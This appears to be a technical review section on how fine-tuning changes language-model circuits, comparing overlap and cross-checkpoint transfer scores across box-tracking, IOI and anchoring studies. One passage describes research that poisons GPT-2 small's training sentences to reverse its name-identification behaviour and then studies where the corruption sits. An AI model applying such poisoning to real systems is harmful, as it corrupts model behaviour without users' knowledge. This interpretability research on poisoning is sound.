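| Study | Training | Units and cut-off | Main result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | supervised tuning; reinforcement learning | heads; learned mask selecting about half the model | 52% and 68% of the original heads retained | 46% and 51% |
| Park and colleagues | distillation; supervised tuning; GRPO | heads; top 5,000 edges, then a threshold of 0.1 | 32, 34 and 19–20 new heads | about 21% of old heads retained for distillation, against a reported two thirds |
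| Tigges and colleagues | original pretraining | nodes; smallest circuit with 80% of performance | smoothed similarity higher in larger models | depends on each circuit's size |
| Ou and colleagues | further pretraining on new facts | nodes and edges; top 6–25% of edges | similarity to the final circuit rises, then levels off | edge Jaccard index of 0.03–0.14 |
| Yao and colleagues | further pretraining in two stages | edges; 70% faithfulness target | less overlap where earlier training helped more | depends on each circuit's size |

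The percentages in different rows are not directly comparable. Retaining 68% of a circuit's heads is weaker evidence of preservation when the circuit includes half the model's heads than retaining 68% of its edges would be if it included only 5% of the model's edges. The studies also measure overlap against different models, including the starting model, previous checkpoints, the final checkpoint and a second tuned model.

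Comparisons within a study are safer because the extraction method stays the same, although the prompts differ in *Thinking Sparks!*. In both Qwen studies, reinforcement learning changed the list of heads less than supervised tuning did. The two studies found circuits in different ways, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size, but neither study separates the effect of the type of training from the effect of how far the weights moved. A fair test would start both types of training from the same checkpoint, stop them at the same accuracy or the same distance in weights, and compare the two overlaps with the self-overlap of the starting model.

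## Running the base model's circuit inside the tuned model

A head or edge that drops out of the circuit after fine-tuning may still work in the tuned model. Researchers can test this by running the base circuit inside the tuned model and measuring its cross-checkpoint faithfulness, or how much of the tuned model's performance it recovers.

### The test and its two denominators

The researcher runs the usual faithfulness check on the tuned model, ablating every node or edge outside the base circuit. The replacement values must also come from the tuned model, because the base model's activations could differ slightly from those the tuned model normally produces. The score would then mix the effect of removing information with the effect of this mismatch.

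Let $M_T$ be the tuned model's performance, $M_T(C_B)$ its performance when only the base circuit is intact, and $M_T(\emptyset)$ its performance when everything is ablated. The two normalisations of faithfulness then become:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{M_T(C_B)}{M_T}, \qquad \text{gap share} = \frac{M_T(C_B) - M_T(\emptyset)}{M_T - M_T(\emptyset)}$$

The ratio is only meaningful if an ablated model scores about zero. On a task where the model chooses between two names, a fully ablated model that guesses gets 50% accuracy, so even an empty circuit would have a ratio of at least 0.5. If the ablated model scores below zero, the ratio is too low, as in the example of naming a capital's country.

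The gap share becomes unstable when the gap is small. In one of the comparisons by Owusu and colleagues, corrupting the prompt changes the metric by only 0.12 logits, so a shift of 0.06 logits in the circuit's output would move the gap share by 50 percentage points. The value can also go far above 100% when the circuit overshoots the full model. Some summaries clip such values to 100%, which makes an overshoot look like a perfect transfer.

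Neither percentage shows how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the base circuit accounts for, because both compare the circuit with the tuned model alone. A third number does:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{M_T(C_B) - M_B}{M_T - M_B}$$

where $M_B$ is the full base model's performance. This is negative if the base circuit does worse inside the tuned model than the whole base model did before training.

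### Controls

A transfer score is hard to interpret without a control. The usual control is a set of random circuits with the same number of heads or edges as the base circuit. It tests whether any circuit of that size would do well, but random circuits are easy to outperform, because ablating 95% of a model's edges at random normally destroys its performance. A circuit of the same size from an unrelated task is a stricter control, as it is for overlap.

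The tuned model's own circuit, extracted with the same method at the same size, gives a baseline for how well the method works in that model. If that circuit recovers only 41% of the gap, a base circuit that also recovers 41% performs just as well. In their 2024 comparison of tasks, Hanna and colleagues apply this control by dividing the faithfulness of each circuit borrowed from another task by that of the task's own circuit.

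The reverse transfer runs the tuned model's circuit inside the base model. If it works there, the components that fine-tuning added to the circuit could already do the task before fine-tuning. If it fails but the base circuit still works in the tuned model, fine-tuning has probably given some components a new role.

### Keeping track of boxes in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* is an early example of the test, using Llama-7B as the base model and three fine-tuned versions of it. Its prompts list seven objects in seven labelled boxes, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all the weights. The arithmetic data contained no boxes, but training on it raised accuracy on this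 task from 66% to 82%.

The researchers extracted the base circuit by path patching. It has 72 attention heads in four groups, counting a head once for each token position where it matters. Five structure readers gather information at the first mention of the box in question. Twenty position detectors use this information at the second mention to determine the correct object's position in the list. Seven position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt, where 40 value fetchers use it to find the object and copy its name. All the MLP blocks stay active, so running the circuit in a tuned model also includes any improvement that training made to them.

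To run the circuit, the researchers set every other head to its average output and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. They report the ratio.

| Model | All heads | Llama-7B's circuit | Random heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The random figures are averages over ten sets with the same number of heads at each position. They are below the 0.14 expected from naming one of the seven objects at random, so these ablated models must usually name something other than the seven objects. Because the floor is so close to zero, the ratio and the gap share would be nearly the same.

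Vicuna's ratio of 0.97 is hard to interpret as evidence that the base circuit accounts for gains from fine-tuning, because Vicuna is hardly better at the task than Llama. Goat's ratio of 0.89 overstates how much of the improvement the base circuit explains, since a circuit that performed only as well as the untuned Llama would already have a ratio of 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. The base circuit reaches 0.73 in Goat, which is 0.07 of the 0.16 gain, or 44%. In FLoat it accounts for 38% of the gain. In both models, more than half of the improvement therefore depends on heads outside the base circuit.

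### The tuned circuits and the reverse transfer

The researchers also extracted circuits from Goat and FLoat, each with 175 heads. In each tuned model, 54 of the 72 base heads reappear in the same group, which gives a containment of 0.75 and a Jaccard index of 0.28. The highest possible index for circuits of these sizes is 0.41. About four heads would reappear by chance, so the overlap is real. But a quarter of the base circuit is missing, so the researchers' description of both circuits as approximately containing the base circuit is stronger than their counts support.

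Five of the missing value fetchers from Llama's circuit appear among Goat's position transmitters, which act at the same token. Counting them raises the containment to 0.82. But FLoat's circuit lacks head 21.3, which the paper's diagram uses to represent the value fetchers.

The growth from 72 heads to 175 is weak evidence that fine-tuning added components. Path patching ranks heads but gives no clear cutoff. The researchers started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each tuned model, then removed those that contributed little. The base model also had heads outside the circuit that could do some of the same work. When the researchers ablated the seven position transmitters, the full Llama model still got 23% of the prompts right, while the circuit got 2%.

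The reverse transfers give more information about the extra heads. The table shows accuracy for each circuit in each model.

| Heads left active | In Llama-7B | In Goat-7B | In FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's circuit (72) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat's circuit (175) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat's circuit (175) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| all heads | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Goat's circuit performs 1.17 times as well in Llama as all of Llama's heads together. The heads that Goat's circuit adds to Llama's could therefore already contribute to the task before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that some heads outside the circuit make the right answer less likely, so ablating them improves performance.

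Another possible explanation for Goat's gain is that fine-tuning mainly made the heads outside the circuit interfere less. Goat's accuracy is 0.16 higher than Llama's with all heads active, but only 0.04 higher with just the heads in Goat's circuit active. FLoat's results don't fit this explanation, because its gain with only its own circuit active is 0.13, most of the full 0.16. With 500 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02, so differences of a few hundredths are uncertain.

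Cross-model activation patching also supports the view that the circuit itself became stronger. The researchers ran Llama and Goat on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from Goat into Llama. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. The same worked with FLoat. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped, though less. The base model could evidently still use the tuned heads' outputs.

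The researchers also tested what information the heads carry by patching in activations from a prompt in which the right object stood at a different place in the list. If a group of heads carries position, the model should then name the object at that place in the original list. In all four models, the position detectors and transmitters passed this test, and the value fetchers carried the object itself. The tests could not identify what information the structure readers carried in any of the models. These results are better evidence of a shared algorithm than the transfer ratios, which would look the same if the heads had swapped functions.

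### Indirect objects after clean and corrupted training

Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved box tracking as a side effect, whereas Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small directly on its best-known task, indirect object identification (IOI). They fine-tuned it for between 1 and 100 epochs on 6,360 sentences. At each stage they extracted a new circuit by path patching and also ran the original IOI circuit in the tuned model. They report the absolute gap between the two circuits' logit differences. On the natural assumption that the new heads help, the original circuit's score is the new circuit's score minus this gap. The figures for the model before fine-tuning come from Wang and colleagues.

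| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Original circuit | Ratio for the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | – | 3.10 | 87% |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.02 | 79% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.30 | 80% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.78 | 89% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 15.82 | 94% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 22.40 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.24 | 98% |

After one to three epochs of fine-tuning, the original circuit performs worse in the tuned model than it did in the base model, but with further training it performs better than it did in the base model. Chhabra and colleagues call the overall process amplification, in which existing heads perform their original functions more strongly and other heads start to perform the same functions. For example, name mover 9.9 attends less to the repeated name, and backup head 10.10 becomes a regular name mover,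 with its direct contribution to the logits rising from 0.4 to 1.8. The heads that lower the correct name's logit also become stronger, even after long training, which is surprising because they work against the training objective.

The new circuit's reported size keeps growing, from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100, an increase of about 40%. The contribution of the heads outside the original circuit falls from 2.2 logits at three epochs (19% of the new circuit's score) to 0.41 at 100 epochs (1.5%). If the original heads all stayed in the circuit, its Jaccard index with the original circuit would have fallen during training while the transfer score rose.

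GPT-2 small could already do IOI before this training, so the increase from 3.56 to 26.83 largely reflects greater confidence. The ratio is useful here because it stays the same if training multiplies all the logits by the same factor. But it only measures where in the model the task is done, so a score of 98% doesn't show that the model does the task better.

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on damaged versions of the same sentences, a form of data poisoning. In one dataset, the final name was the subject instead of the recipient, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 raised the logit of the repeated name, and the heads that had suppressed the correct name now suppressed the repeated one. The S-inhibition heads no longer had much effect.

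If the original circuit scored −10 in this corrupted model, its ratio would be 0.90, as good as Goat's, even though the circuit would be giving the wrong name. A report of the percentage therefore has to include the raw score, particularly when fine-tuning might have reversed the behaviour.

A second dataset replaced the final name with a random one. After three epochs, the model still ranked the right name first in the paper's example, with "Mary" at a logit of 21.70, "Elizabeth" at 21.40 and "Melissa" at 21.34. But the name movers had lost their ability to copy a name from the sentence. A test that checked only whether the right name came first would have missed this loss in that example. A third dataset, which replaced the repeated name in the middle of the sentence, did not significantly change the mechanisms.

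The researchers conclude that corruption is localised in the original circuit, mainly because copying attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original one has its largest effects at the circuit's heads. A few effects appear elsewhere, such as at head 8.11, which is not a name mover in the original circuit but begins to copy the repeated name. The result was different in their parallel experiment on Greater-Than, where they trained the model to complete year spans with an earlier year. After three epochs, most of the attention heads had dropped out of the circuit, and the MLP blocks now favoured earlier years. Fine-tuning reversed the behaviour in both experiments, but a comparison of nodes would show a large change in the Greater-Than circuit and a much smaller one in the first experiment.

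Retraining the corrupted IOI models on correct sentences restored their performance on the task within a few epochs. The circuits that Chhabra and colleagues then found were 95% and 96% faithful, and they reused the original heads and added some new ones. The researchers call this neuroplasticity. It is unclear how much the original weights contributed to the recovery, since a few epochs of corrupted training may have left the weights close to where they started. The experiment shows that two checkpoints can have similar circuits even though the behaviour reversed between them.

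### Anchoring before and after instruction tuning

Owusu and colleagues ran edge-level transfers in both directions for the anchoring task. The prompts are multiple-choice questions with nine numbers as options. Each includes an irrelevant number, either below the right answer (a low anchor) or above it (a high anchor), which the clean version replaces with a string of X's. The metric is the logit of the right option minus the logit of the option that matches the irrelevant number. The gap between the two versions is therefore how far the irrelevant number moves the metric, and a faithful circuit keeps the model's answer where it would be without that number.

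The table shows the gap share when the model keeps only 5% of its edges. The other-anchor column uses a circuit extracted from the same model with the opposite kind of anchor.

| Model that runs the circuit | Anchor | Gap in logits | Its own circuit | Its circuit for the other anchor | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | low | 3.69 | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
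| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | high | 7.10 | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | low | 0.78 | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | high | 1.41 | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | low | 1.28 | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | high | 2.29 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | low | 0.12 | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | high | 0.31 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |

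The upper four rows show a base model's circuit run in its tuned version, and the lower four show the reverse. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero in all eight cases. The transferred circuit recovers less of the gap than the model's own circuit in five cases and more in the other three. Owusu and colleagues emphasise two of the five decreases, from 0.917 to 0.291 when Qwen2.5-7B runs the tuned version's circuit and from 0.408 to 0.166 when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct runs the base version's.

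A higher gap share can mean a worse transfer, because a share above 1 overshoots the gap. With the base circuit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a gap share of 1.863, overshooting the 3.69-logit gap by 86%, or about 3.2 logits. In Qwen2.5-7B the share falls to 0.291, a shortfall of only 0.9 logits. A circuit can overshoot if it keeps the edges that favour the right answer and leaves out those that oppose it. The percentages in the low-anchor Llama-3.1-8B row are the least informative, because the difference between 0.678 and 0.405 is about 0.03 logits.

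The results for the opposite anchor also weaken the case that instruction tuning causes the instability. Swapping in the same model's circuit for the opposite anchor changes the gap share by an average of 0.27 in absolute value, compared with 0.36 for a circuit from the other version. Instruction tuning therefore seems to add some instability, but most of it exists without tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own high-anchor circuit recovers twice as much of the low-anchor gap as its low-anchor circuit does, so the ranking for low anchors was probably poor. Qwen2.5-7B recovers 0.777 of its low-anchor gap with the tuned version's high-anchor circuit, but only 0.291 with the tuned version's low-anchor circuit, which would be odd if instruction tuning had moved the mechanism elsewhere. Resampling the 100 questions behind these prompts would show how much the scores vary by chance.

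Larger circuits transfer better. Owusu and colleagues repeated the test at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They clipped the scores to the range from 0 to 1, plotted them against circuit size, and summarised each curve by the area under it. The areas are 0.915 to 0.971 for the models' own circuits and 0.903 to 0.985 for the borrowed ones. Random circuits usually have an area of about 0.25, the same as a curve that stays at zero up to half of the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1.

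The area depends little on sparse circuits, since sizes up to 5% make up only a twentieth of the axis. A circuit that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% would still have an area of about 0.925. The area does limit how badly the larger circuits can do. For Qwen2.5-7B with the tuned version's low-anchor circuit, the area is 0.910. If the curve never falls as edges are added, the circuit must recover at least half of the gap with 10% of the edges and at least 80% with 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the base version's low-anchor circuit has a larger area than the model's own (0.939 against 0.915), so the base version's circuit very likely overtakes the model's own beyond 5%.

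Instruction tuning did not change the broad location of the circuits. Owusu and colleagues summed the absolute edge scores by the layer where each edge starts. In both Qwen versions, most of the score comes from the middle and later layers, while in both Llama versions it comes from earlier layers and drops sharply after the middle. The mix of edge types is also stable, with connections between heads making up 69% of the high-anchor circuit in Qwen2.5-7B and 70% in its tuned version. These measures are coarse. A layer contains thousands of edges, so two circuits with no edges in common could have the same profile. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that tuning reordered edges within the same region of the network.

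### When overlap and transfer disagree

Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined how well overlap predicts transfer, using circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. They ran each task's circuit on every other task and compared the result with the two circuits' Jaccard index. The correlation was 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, so overlap seems to be a good substitute for the transfer test.

Much of this correlation comes from the extremes. Most pairs of tasks have little overlap and almost no transfer, while a few pairs, such as three versions of Greater-Than, have a lot of both. Between the extremes, overlap predicts little. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) have a node Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reaches only 0.20 on the category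 task. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the category circuit's larger size. They tested whether containment would be a better measure of similarity. It reflected the category circuit's wide coverage but overstated the similarity of pairs such as categories and Greater-Than, whose circuits transfer poorly.

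For both the category and capital tasks, the base and tuned models' circuits overlap much less in edges than in nodes, yet the category circuit transfers fairly well. The few shared edges may carry most of the effect, or the base circuit may be large enough to contain a working route of its own, as with the nearly disjoint IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Good transfer shows that the base model's route still works after fine-tuning, even if its edges have dropped out of the top 5%, but the tuned model may not rely on that route. A researcher can test whether it does by ablating the base circuit inside the tuned model and leaving everything else intact. If performance hardly falls, the tuned model has another way to do the task.

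High overlap with poor transfer usually suggests that the circuit lacks a few important connections. On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, the EAP circuit shares more nodes and edges with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit does. But it has poor faithfulness, probably because it lacks the edge into the first MLP block. For Greater-Than, the smallest EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit is only 51% faithful. When a base circuit fails in a tuned model despite high overlap, fine-tuning may have made an edge outside the circuit essential, or the extraction may have missed an edge that was always essential. Adding edges from the tuned model's own circuit in small groups would show which ones restore performance. Running the base circuit in the base model would show whether it already lacked essential edges there.

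The two measures can disagree even within a single model, depending on circuit size. Owusu and colleagues compared the circuits for low and high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at several circuit sizes and averaged the transfer in the two directions.

| Edges kept | Share of edges in common | Transfer between anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.96 |

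As the circuits get larger, the share of common edges hardly changes, but transfer rises from near zero to nearly complete. A circuit with 1% of the edges may be too small to work even on the prompts used to find it, so two such circuits can share most of their edges and still both fail.

Comparisons between checkpoints tend to show moderate overlap, the range where overlap predicts transfer least well. Llama-7B's box-tracking circuit has a Jaccard index of 0.28 with Goat's and recovers 89% of Goat's accuracy. The anchoring circuits of the base and instruction-tuned models have a Jaccard index of 0.47 to 0.49, and their transfer scores range from 0.17 to 1.86.
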